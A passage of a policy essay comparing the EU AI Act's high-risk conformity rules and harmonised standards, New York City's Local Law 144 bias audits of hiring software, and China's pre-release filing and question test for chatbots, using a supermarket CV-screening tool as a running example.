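### Bringing a CV tool to market

The developer, which the Act calls the provider, starts with risk management under Article 9. It must identify foreseeable risks, reduce them and test the tool against metrics and thresholds fixed in advance. For example, the developer might identify the risk that the tool marks down people with career gaps, decide how large a difference between men's and women's scores to accept, and then compare the scores. The thresholds must suit the tool's purpose, but the Act gives no figures.

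The developer records this work in a technical file, which Article 11 requires and Annex IV describes in detail. The main contents are:

- the tool's intended purpose and the other software it works with
- its design and the main choices behind it
- where the data came from and how the developer labelled and cleaned it
- the test procedures, measures and results, including accuracy for particular groups of people
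- the risks, and how human users can oversee the tool
- the standards the developer followed, or its own solutions where it followed none
- a plan for in-service monitoring, which means collecting evidence on the tool's behaviour after release

A good model card covers some of the same subjects as the technical file, but the public can read the card. The developer keeps the file for ten years and shows it to the authorities if they ask. An applicant the tool rejected has no right to see it.

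*TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025) provides templates for technical files, with separate ones for data, models and applications so that each team can describe the part it knows. It recommends that a company never edit an old version of the file, and write a new one when the system changes. If an applicant complained about being rejected in March, for example, an inspector would need to know how the system worked that month.

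The next step is conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements before it goes on sale. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) identifies two routes: internal control by the developer, and assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation approved by a national authority to do this work. Article 43 determines which route applies.

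| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| CV tools and most other Annex III uses, such as credit scoring | The developer |
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The developer, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications; otherwise a notified body |
| AI in regulated products, such as lifts | Whoever the product's own safety law names, often a notified body |

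The developer of the CV tool therefore checks its own work, signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking and registers the tool in an EU database. Most entries are public, but they contain much less than the technical file. No outsider has to run the tool before it goes on sale. Authorities can investigate afterwards. For a large company, the maximum fine for breaking the high-risk duties is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If violations are found, that is a much stronger deterrent than California's $1 million per violation.

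### How a private standard gains legal force

The Act states in general terms what a high-risk system must achieve and leaves most of the technical detail to harmonised standards. The EU has regulated products this way since 1985.

The European Commission first sends a request to CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) describes the usual next steps. Experts from national delegations write a draft in JTC 21, a joint committee on AI. Outsiders can comment on the draft during an enquiry, and the national standards bodies then hold a formal vote. An annex matches the clauses of the standard to the parts of the law they support. The Commission reviews the finished text and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

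Publication creates a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities presume that a developer who follows the standard has met the legal requirements the standard covers. If an inspector doubted the quality of the CV tool's training data, the developer could show that it had followed a method the Commission had already accepted. The inspector would then need a reason to think that this was not enough. Without a standard, the developer would have to defend its own method in detail.

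Developers can prove compliance without following the standards, but few may want to, because their own proof would cost more and might fail. In *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, a doctoral thesis based partly on interviews with JTC 21 experts, Gornet (2025) considers such standards often compulsory in practice.

### The first finished standard

JTC 21's first standard for the Act is EN 18286 (prEN 18286 in draft), which covers quality management. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, reports that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that it became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission published its decision in the Official Journal.

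CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates when it says "This standard changes everything." EN 18286 supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires developers to have a quality management system with procedures for design, testing, data and record-keeping. In Mueller and Yoo's terms, it is a management standard. The CV tool's developer could follow it perfectly and still gain no presumption that the tool is accurate or that its training data is balanced.

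Even this standard took work, because the European Commission had refused to accept an existing international one, ISO/IEC 42001, in its place. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that the two texts differed fundamentally in their purpose and their concept of risk. International management standards usually define risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, while the Act defines it as the likelihood and severity of harm. A company that considered only its own objectives might rate unfairly rejecting applicants as a small risk, since they seldom sue.

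The other main standards were still unfinished in 2026. CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out for enquiry in May, as did the cybersecurity draft. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* gives January 2027 as the cybersecurity standard's publication date. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists 18 JTC 21 standards as published and 35 as in development. The first figure overstates progress, because the published documents include background reports and a standard on the skills of AI ethicists.

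### Late standards and the postponement

According to a timeline from the Council of the EU, the Commission first requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025, and a second request moved the deadline to August 2026. The high-risk duties were due to begin that same month, so developers would have had no time to apply the standards even if JTC 21 had met the new deadline.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC introduced an exceptional measure to save time. A draft approved at the enquiry stage can skip the formal vote, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). JTC 21 then saves the comments from the enquiry for the next version.

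This was not enough, and in June 2026 the European Parliament and the Council approved a delay. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties were originally due to start.

The recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026) list the late standards as one reason the compliance burden was heavier than legislators had expected. They also mention that countries were late in setting up their authorities and conformity assessment arrangements. The late standards were therefore an important cause of the delay, but not the only one.

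The delay was also a choice, because a developer can comply without a harmonised standard by documenting its own solutions, and Article 41 lets the European Commission write "common specifications" where standards are missing or inadequate. In February 2026 the Commission said it was concerned about the delays but had no plans to write such specifications, though it might issue guidance. There was a reasonable case for waiting, since a small developer would have struggled to guess what inspectors wanted and some countries had no inspectors ready. But job applicants will wait another sixteen months for the Act's protection, partly because of the pace of a private committee.

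### Why the standards contain few numbers

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. To turn this into a number for the CV tool, someone must first decide what a correct answer is. They could use the judgement of expert recruiters, although the recruiters might be biased. Suppose the recruiters would shortlist 100 of 1,000 applicants. A tool that rejected everyone would agree with them about the other 900, so it would be 90 per cent accurate without finding a single good applicant. It would be better to count how many of the 100 the tool finds, but someone would still have to decide how many it may miss.

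Robustness is no easier. An applicant's score might change by three points when they save the same CV in another format. That could decide the outcome for someone with a score of 69, just below the supermarket's cut-off, but not for someone with a score of 40.

Bisconti and Galisai point to further difficulties that are specific to AI. The same model can give different outputs for the same input, a small change in the data can greatly reduce performance, and developers update their models often. As a partial technical solution, they suggest that laboratories stop expecting identical outputs, repeat each test under controlled variations, and check that the measured property stays within agreed limits. Two laboratories could then agree that a tool misses between 8 and 10 per cent of good applicants, even if they never saw the same scores.

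This method still wouldn't show whether 10 per cent is too many. Bisconti and Galisai point out that a miss rate acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They therefore want general standards to prescribe methods, procedures and records, and separate standards for each sector to set the thresholds.

Gornet argues that standards organisations keep their texts general to avoid hard value judgements. She thinks the resulting standards repeat the broad principles of earlier ethics charters and remain too vague to apply. She too recommends standards for specific uses.

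Both explanations are probably right, but they apply to different cases. The technical explanation accounts for the lack of a single accuracy threshold for all AI, but not for the lack of a threshold for hiring. Anyone with the logs from a hiring system can quickly compare men's and women's pass rates, but it is hard to agree on how large a gap is too large.

The Commission itself wants more precise standards. Its review checklist calls for reproducible tests, and for requirements on the product's properties rather than the company's competence or resources. About a dozen officials applied the checklist to all the drafts in February 2025 and identified the level of detail in the technical requirements as one of the main problems. The checklist fits awkwardly with a standard like EN 18286, because the article it supports, Article 17, is about how the company works.

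### How much of the Act a test can check

Buscemi and colleagues divided the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems into 11 requirements and listed 66 methods of checking them. They classified each method as a control, which examines procedures, documents or safeguards, or as a test, which measures how the system behaves. Only 13 of the 66 methods are tests.

| Requirement | Methods | Of which tests |
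|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | 7 | 0 |
| Robustness and safety | 7 | 5 |
| Privacy and data governance | 9 | 1 |
| Transparency | 8 | 2 |
| Fairness | 5 | 2 |
| Social and environmental well-being | 3 | 1 |
| Accountability | 5 | 0 |
| Quality management | 4 | 0 |
| Risk management | 9 | 1 |
| Technical documentation | 5 | 1 |
| Record-keeping | 4 | 0 |

This share comes from one list and counts every method equally, though some matter more than others. For the CV tool, a single comparison of scores across groups might reveal more than all four checks on quality management. Buscemi and colleagues also took many of their methods from an auditors' manual and from management standards, which naturally favour controls.

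The line between the two categories is also blurred. Buscemi and colleagues count confirming that a human can override the system as a control, though an inspector could test this by trying it. They count attacks by friendly experts as a test, but their listed method is to check whether the developer carries out such attacks. The true share could therefore be somewhat higher or lower than a fifth. Either way, someone who worked through the list would spend most of their time on procedures and paperwork, where Power's worries about ritual auditing apply most.

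### Compliance checks written as code

Software can do some of this checking. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) turns Articles 8 to 15 into 43 pass-or-fail checks. Some run before a company releases or updates a system, and others run while the system is in use. Each check produces a record that refers to the relevant article.

Their treatment of robustness shows how they deal with the missing numbers. The developer declares three figures, and the software calculates the pass threshold from them:

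threshold = the larger of (floor) and (baseline − tolerance)

The baseline is the performance that the developer claims in its technical file, the tolerance is the largest drop the developer will accept, and the floor is a minimum taken from a published benchmark or a standard. Suppose a developer claims that its chatbot resists 95 per cent of attacks, accepts a drop of 5 points and uses a floor of 85 per cent. The threshold is 90 per cent. If the developer had claimed only 88 per cent, subtracting 5 points would give 83, so the floor of 85 would apply instead. A modest claim makes the test easier to pass, much as a vague safety framework is easier to comply with under California's law.

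Paul and Nandy tried the checks on two company systems, an advisory chatbot and a generator of marketing text. The software found all 12 problems that a manual audit by lawyers and engineers had found. For the chatbot, the work took 18 hours instead of 72, and people spent 14 of the 18 hours reviewing the failures the software flagged.

A yearly inspection could easily have missed one of the problems. The company rebuilt the chatbot's library of reference documents every week. Over six weeks and three of these rebuilds, the share of fabricated answers on a fixed set of 500 questions rose from 3.2 to 7.1 per cent. The Act requires a new conformity assessment only after a "substantial modification", and it is unclear whether new documents count as one when the model stays the same. The software detected the first rebuild by comparing a digital fingerprint of the library with the one from the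 last assessment.

These results are promising, but the trial was small. It compared the software with a manual audit, so it could not reveal problems that both the software and the auditors missed. The thresholds still rest on expert judgement, and a pass shows only that the system met the numbers its developer declared. Paul and Nandy accept this, but argue that an assessor can at least see the declared numbers and challenge them.

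Their software does not cover quality management, the conformity assessment procedure or registration, all of which they regard as organisational matters. The checks therefore leave out quality management, the only subject with a finished harmonised standard. Software could do more of the checking if future standards included measurable thresholds.

### Who settles questions of rights

Before the AI Act, harmonised standards dealt mainly with product safety, so engineers were the obvious people to write them. The Act also aims to protect fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination. In *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Galvagna (2023) argued that standards bodies seemed to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret such rights. The European Commission (2025) acknowledged that including fundamental rights in a product safety law "might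 appear as a new challenge".

The membership of JTC 21 adds to the concern. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 committee members, of whom 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55 per cent (Euronews, 2025). Civil society made up 9 per cent. The Commission, however, cites a 2025 survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee.

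The two figures could both be roughly right if some consultants described themselves as independent in the survey. Without the consultancies, companies made up only 38 per cent in the campaigners' count. Outsiders can't easily check, because the committee's membership list does not include employers and its code of conduct restricts members from revealing one another's affiliations.

The number of members is also a poor measure of influence. The experts Gornet interviewed told her that large companies send teams, while academics and civil society groups struggle to find the time and money to take part. The EU funds some of these groups, giving the consumer organisation ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and the European Trade Union Confederation €366,000 for standards work on all subjects. Industry has more resources in JTC 21, but other groups also take part in its work. ANEC helped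 to draft EN 18286 from the start, and an association of small businesses leads the working group responsible for it.

The Commission defends the system on the grounds that the work needs technical and industrial expertise, that companies are the main users of the standards, and that anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry. Bisconti and Galisai add that without shared standards, each developer would prove compliance in its own way, and assessors could hardly compare the results. Public authorities also make the final decision, since the Commission can refuse to publish a reference to a standard, and the European Parliament or a member state can formally object to one that it has published.

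The European Ombudsman (2026) largely accepted the Commission's account. Corporate Europe Observatory had complained about secrecy and industry dominance, and on 25 November the Ombudsman closed the case, finding no maladministration. She was satisfied that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but stressed that transparency is important. The committee's agendas and minutes remain closed to the public. The Commission maintains that drafts are not part of EU law until it publishes a reference, and that releasing the preparatory papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

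The practical case is convincing for matters such as log formats and test methods, where mistakes are mainly technical and engineers are best placed to spot them. It is weaker for value judgements, such as how many good applicants a CV tool may wrongly reject. The faster procedure of 2025 weakens it further, because comments held until the next version cannot improve the text developers follow until then.

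The one standard finished so far for the Act is about management, and general standards will probably leave most thresholds open, so industry experts have not written their own answers to these questions into European law. Unless someone sets a limit for hiring, the developer of the CV tool will decide how large a gap between men and women is acceptable. It will record that figure in a file that applicants cannot read, and then assess its own tool against the figure. More seats for unions and consumer groups on JTC 21 would change this only if the committee or the legislators were willing to set a limit.

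## New York City's required bias audits of hiring software

In New York City, the supermarket would have to pay an independent auditor to test its CV tool for bias every year, and publish a summary of the results. The city passed this requirement, Local Law 144, in late 2021, and it took effect on 5 July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. The law places duties on deployers but not on developers, partly because the city has no power over developers based elsewhere.

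### What the law requires

Local Law 144 covers software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defines this phrase in its rules. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the law therefore applies only if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those reached by people.

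The law covers the supermarket because its recruiters never read the CVs that score 70 or below. If the supermarket told them to read every CV and treat the score as one of several equally important factors, the law would not cover its use of the same tool.

A covered employer must have an independent auditor test the tool every year, post a summary of the latest audit on its website, and tell candidates that it will use the tool and what the tool assesses. Wright and colleagues point out that the employer need not offer another way to apply unless some other law requires one, for instance for a disabled applicant. Other candidates who object to the tool may have to apply elsewhere, although DLA Piper describes the notice as informing candidates of a right to opt out.

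Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one job advertisement or one applicant, so employers can't easily work out what breaking it would cost.

Local Law 144 has no pass threshold, unlike the question test that China applies to chatbots before release. An employer could publish a terrible result, keep using the tool and still comply with the law, although other anti-discrimination laws would apply.

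### The impact ratio

The audit's main measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) gives the example of 100 men and 100 women who apply for a job. If the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the impact ratios are 1 for the men and 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8 for the women. The law requires these figures for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Black women.

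The 0.8 threshold comes from the four-fifths rule in US federal guidelines of 1978. Federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring practice puts a group at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it. The women's ratio in the example is exactly 0.8, and it would have been 0.78 if the tool had advanced 39 of them. The rule is only a rough guide, and courts do not treat it as the legal test for discrimination. A ratio below 0.8 may lead to an investigation, but an employer can still be sued when the ratio is higher.

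Many tools score people instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor counts how many people in each group scored above the median of the whole sample. Gerchick and colleagues call this unrealistic, because employers set their own cut-offs. At the supermarket's cut-off of 70, the women's ratio was 0.67. If the median score was 50, and 310 of the 600 men and 190 of the 400 women scored above it, the ratio at the median would be 0.92. The audit would not show the larger gap at 70, the score that decided whose CV a recruiter read.

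An impact ratio is easy to calculate because the auditor doesn't need to know which applicants were qualified. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) point out in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* that leaving out qualifications is also the ratio's main limitation. A tool that chose applicants by lottery would have ratios close to 1 but be useless. The ratio also doesn't show who later got an interview or a job.

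### Missing audits and "null compliance"

Few employers have published an audit. Two months after the law took effect, Fleischer-Black reported in *NYC AI Audit Law* finding audit results from five companies. That autumn, Wright and colleagues organised 155 Cornell University students to search for audits and notices from 391 employers as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. After checking the students' findings and emailing the employers, the team had 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Eleven employers had published both.

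The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law by failing to post an audit. Wright and colleagues list seven possible explanations for a missing document. The employer may not use such a tool, may not know about the law, may have decided that the law does not cover its tool, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have an audit that it chose not to post, may send its notices privately, or may have put everything on a page that nobody can find. Some of these are legal and some are not, and an outsider can't tell which applies, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Researchers can count the employers that comply publicly but can't calculate a compliance rate, because nobody knows how many employers the law covers.

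Of the 26 employers that answered the team's emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that the law did not cover its type of tool.

Some evidence suggests that employers hide bad results. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the audit. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8 before their study began, though the employer may have stopped using the tool in New York.

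A lawyer might reasonably advise the supermarket to conceal a ratio of 0.6 and risk the fine. At $1,500 a day, the fine adds up to $547,500 over a year, but a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and publishing the ratio would help the people suing.

The study's sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops and warehouses. The students also did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. But even if there are many more notices than the students found, applicants benefit little from audits that trained searchers can't find.

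### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues ran a much longer search, from July 2023 to early November 2024, and found 44 reports containing 116 audits. They counted the results for one tool and one type of job as one audit. The reports covered only about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue.

Fifty-three per cent of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of the low ratios appeared when auditors separated applicants by race, or by race and sex together, and none came from comparing men with women overall.

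The earlier study by Wright and colleagues found nine ratios below 0.8 among 386, or about 2 per cent. This cannot be compared directly with the 53 per cent, because Wright and colleagues counted individual ratios, while Gerchick and colleagues counted audits with at least one low ratio. An audit may report a dozen or more ratios, and some groups are so small that a few decisions could produce a low ratio by chance. The 53 per cent is therefore a reason to investigate these tools, but weaker evidence that half of them discriminate.

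Some high ratios are also uninformative. The city's rules allow auditors to use "test data" when an employer has too few real applications, and 16 per cent of the reports used it. In at least one case, the scores came from a random number generator, which produces ratios close to 1 regardless of how the tool treats real people. Another set of test data produced identical selection rates for every group.

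Neither kind of test data shows much about the tool, but companies sometimes describe such audits confidently. Gerchick and colleagues found a dashboard that showed every result in green, though it was based entirely on test data. One auditor announced whether tools had "passed" its standards, even where most applicants' race or sex was unknown, and the team found no published audit in which it had failed one. Abdu and Jacobs's criticism of home-made standards also applies here.

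In 86 per cent of the audits, the researchers also could not find the date when the employer began using the tool, although the law requires that date. They could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, despite the duty to audit every year.

### Applicants with no recorded race or sex

Applicants often decline to state their race or sex, and auditors exclude those who decline from the impact ratios. Some of this information was missing in 83 per cent of the audits, and in several, the applicants with missing information far outnumbered the rest.

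Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much these people could change the results. Suppose that *a* members of a group applied, the tool selected *s* of them, and *x* further applicants have no recorded group. If all *x* belong to this group and the tool rejected them all, the group has *a* + *x* applicants and still only *s* selections. If the tool selected them all, it has *s* + *x* selections. The group's true selection rate must therefore lie between these limits:

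s / (a + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (a + x)

In the earlier example, 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men advanced. If there were another 20 applicants whose sex nobody recorded, the women's rate could be as low as 40/120, or 0.33, and as high as 60/120, or 0.5. If the men's rate stays at 0.5, as the method assumes, the women's impact ratio lies somewhere between 0.67, which is a serious gap, and 1, which is no gap, while the published figure is 0.8.

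It is unlikely that all 20 are women. The researchers also tried assuming that the missing applicants resemble the known ones. In the example, 10 of the 20 would then be women, and the ratio would lie between 0.73 and 0.91.

If all the applicants whose group is unknown could belong to the group in question, 70 per cent of the impact ratios could be below 0.8, compared with 28 per cent if they have the same mix of groups as the other applicants. Gerchick and colleagues emphasise the 70 per cent figure because earlier research suggests that people who withhold this information probably differ from those who give it. But that figure counts the unknown applicants as members of every group at once, which is impossible. Both percentages also assume that the tool rejects all of these applicants, which gives the lowest possible ratios. They show how many published ratios are inconclusive and don't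 estimate how many tools break the four-fifths rule.

Employers could narrow this range because they know which of these applicants the tool selected, even if they don't know their sex. Suppose it selected 9 of the 20. At most 11 of them can be rejected women and at most 9 can be selected women, so the range narrows from 0.67–1 to about 0.72–0.90. The law does not require auditors to report this figure, but Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require it.

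The audits often omit the smallest groups, because auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. Wright and colleagues found that this exclusion removed 20 per cent of the impact ratios, mostly those of Indigenous groups. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who run an auditing company, want the city to abolish the exclusion. The exclusion has a statistical justification, since one decision in a group of ten people changes the selection rate by ten percentage points. But auditors could publish the raw numbers with a warning, which would at least let researchers add them up across employers.

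### The Comptroller's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law in its first two years. The review called the enforcement system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper. The department had looked at 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

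Timko and Schmidt give more detail in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They work for DCI Consulting Group, which performs these audits and so stands to gain from stricter enforcement. The potential violations concerned audit quality, auditor independence, the data and methods, and the public posting of results. The 32 companies came from lists compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union of employers that had already published something. The department had therefore checked only employers that were at least trying to comply in public, and could not have caught one that had posted nothing.

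The department relied mainly on complaints to find other violations, but few reached it. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an IT company's blog post, reports two complaints in two years. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's hotline, 75 per cent of the calls went to the wrong place, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. According to the blog post, the staff made only 12 calls, which is too few for a precise failure rate but enough to show that the hotline was unreliable.

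The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. Its first claim is weak, because it had barely looked for such evidence and null compliance makes it hard to find. The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising better handling of complaints, more technical advice and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to search proactively for violations or to fully investigate all those the Comptroller had flagged.

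The city's approach has become tougher in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, reports that the department has a larger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. In October, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, Levine put enforcing existing laws at the centre of the city's AI strategy. These changes are evidence of greater capacity and intent, but not yet of fines under Local Law 144. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action at all when they published in 2025.

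### Four causes and their repairs

More inspectors would help with only one of the law's problems. If an inspector asked the supermarket for its audit, the supermarket could reply that its recruiters do not rely mainly on the score. To challenge this, the inspector would have to find out how recruiters actually make decisions. Wright and colleagues would remove most of employers' discretion over whether the law applies by covering any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, however the employer uses it. One advantage of the current definition is that it may encourage employers to give people more say in decisions. But it also means that an applicant could meet the same tool at two companies and be protected by the law at only one.

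A second cause is that employers can combine their data. Suppose other employers' use of the CV tool advanced 7,200 of 24,000 men and 6,960 of 24,000 women, and the supermarket adds its own figures of 180 of 600 men and 80 of 400 women. The combined ratio is 0.96, which hides the supermarket's own ratio of 0.67. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in reports posted by different employers, including JetBlue, Pfizer and Burlington, probably because the reports used the same underlying analysis. The rules permit pooling, and a small employer may have too few applicants for a reliable ratio of its own. But a reader usually couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino want audits to use only data from the previous 12 months and from hiring relevant to New York. This would make the audits more relevant, but to separate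 one employer from another, they would also have to show the employer's own figures beside the pooled ones.

The law also imposes no consequences for a bad audit result. Wright and colleagues suggest a minimum impact ratio, even if the figure is arbitrary and blunt. A minimum would give employers a reason to fix or replace a biased tool, but also a stronger reason to claim that the law doesn't cover them. It would therefore work best once employers could no longer avoid the law that way. Wright and colleagues also mention safe harbours, which would protect employers from liability for what they publish. These would probably lead to more honest audits, but might deprive rejected applicants of a legal claim just as they obtained the evidence for it.

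Supporters of Local Law 144 expected some of the pressure on employers to come from federal law, which is now changing. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the Trump administration is attacking the rules on disparate impact (another term for adverse impact), which the EEOC enforces. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency has sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old hiring guidelines, apparently the ones that contain the four-fifths rule. The agency also proposes to stop collecting employers' workforce demographics, according to Law360's *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports*. Local Law 144 takes its race and sex categories from those reports. If the risk of federal enforcement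 falls, New York employers will have less to fear from publishing a bad ratio, but also less reason to improve it.

The fourth cause is that the city enforces the law only in response to complaints. Rejected applicants rarely know that a tool scored their CV, let alone how much weight the recruiters gave the score, so they have little basis for a complaint. Wright and colleagues believed that the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller concluded that the law allows it. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register an audit with the city before they use a tool, and that the city keep every audit on one public site. Inspectors could then spot a missing or outdated audit without a complaint.

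Registration would not show whether the figures in an audit were true. Auditors depend on data from their clients, and the law does not specify how much access they get to the tool. Outside evaluators working inside AI companies also face this problem. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino suggest that regulators randomly select a small share of audited tools and run each one together with its developer and auditor, similar to *Salmonella* sampling in meat inspection.

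### What the law made public

Local Law 144 nevertheless gave researchers data that few other AI laws have provided. Gerchick and colleagues compiled the 116 audits into an open dataset on commercial hiring tools, apparently the first of its kind, and released the code so that others can add to the dataset. In the EU, comparable results for the supermarket's tool would be in a technical file that only the authorities can demand.

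The law requires every audit to use the same formula, so the audits can be compared. Outsiders can't rerun the tools, but they can check the arithmetic. The researchers found tables in which the selection rate did not match the applicant numbers beside it. They also found that 54 per cent of the audits had a ratio above 1, which should be impossible when each group's rate is divided by the highest group's rate. Most of these audits came from one auditor that chose its comparison group differently. Even a simple formula can be interpreted in different ways, but other people can find the discrepancies because the audits are public.

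Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who sell software for complying with the law, welcome it as a precedent for other cities and states. Wright and colleagues, who have no such product, think the law is most likely to change companies from within, by forcing employers to measure what their tools do and discuss whether they need them. One employer told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City. Nobody knows whether that employer's hiring became fairer, because no law requires employers to disclose bias among human recruiters.

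## China's question test for chatbots before release

China sets minimum scores for chatbots. To join the list of services that the authorities have accepted, a company should be able to show that at least 90 per cent of its model's answers to a set of test questions contain nothing the state considers harmful. The public sees only this list, not the scores. New York City, by contrast, makes employers publish a score for their hiring software but sets no minimum.

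The duty to file dates from August 2023, when China's rules on generative AI (AI that produces text, images, audio or video) took effect. It applies to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". This vague phrase covers all typical chatbots and image generators open to the public, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk. In 2024, Bit Wise interviewed several Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the filing.

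### Filing a chatbot

The developer of a new chatbot submits a filing to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, with a safety self-assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also creates accounts so that provincial officials can test the model before its public release. Some lawyers said that the CAC outsources this testing to other agencies. If the officials dislike the answers, the developer adjusts the model and they test it again, sometimes over several rounds.

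The CAC has not published the questions its testers ask, though everyone Bit Wise spoke to agreed that controlling content comes first. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou, quoted in Asia Business Daily's *What Are President Xi Jinping's Achievements?*, said that a CAC team came to the office and monitored meetings, and that the company took several months to pass.

Applications that use a model already on the list go through a simpler process, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice about newly filed services. If the supermarket opened a shop in Shanghai and built a recipe chatbot on such a model, it would only have to register the chatbot with the local CAC office and display the model's name and number.

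### Registration or licence

Two scholars quoted by Bit Wise disagree about whether this control amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang reports that, according to lawyers, many firms now need no licence and merely register their safety assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argues that regulators made registration work more like licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model.

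The wording of the rules supports Zhang's view, since they extend a filing duty that China created in 2022 for recommendation algorithms, which companies could meet up to ten working days after launch. Sheehan's view better matches the practice, because officials test new chatbots before launch and can hold them back. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, warns that the CAC may take down public services that have not filed, particularly if they have many users or generate illegal content. The filing is therefore effectively a licence for the developer of a new model, but much closer to registration for the supermarket's recipe chatbot.

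News reports use both "approval" and "registration", even for the same product. In July 2026 the CAC listed Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, for use on iPhones. China Daily's *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026) calls this an approval, while EconoTimes' *Apple Intelligence Gains China Registration for Tablets and Laptops* (2026) calls it a registration. Apple plans to release the features to Chinese consumers for the first time in December.

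The number of services that have completed the filing has grown quickly, from 64 in December 2023 to 302 in December 2024 (Cui, 2025). It reached 748 by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and 1,245 by 31 October 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China. Another 955 applications had used the easier route.

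The filing has not stopped companies from launching chatbots, but these numbers don't measure how hard it is to pass, because the CAC does not publish failures. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail, because it can always adjust its model and try again. Some companies may spend a long time retrying, and others may have given up.

### Thirty-one kinds of bad answer

Since 1 November 2025, companies have had a national standard to work from, GB/T 45654-2025. *Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025) states that it supports filing, testing and evaluation. Its drafters include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei's cloud company, along with universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

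An answer is acceptable if it contains none of 31 types of risk, which the standard sorts into five groups. The developer must have a minimum number of test questions for each type.

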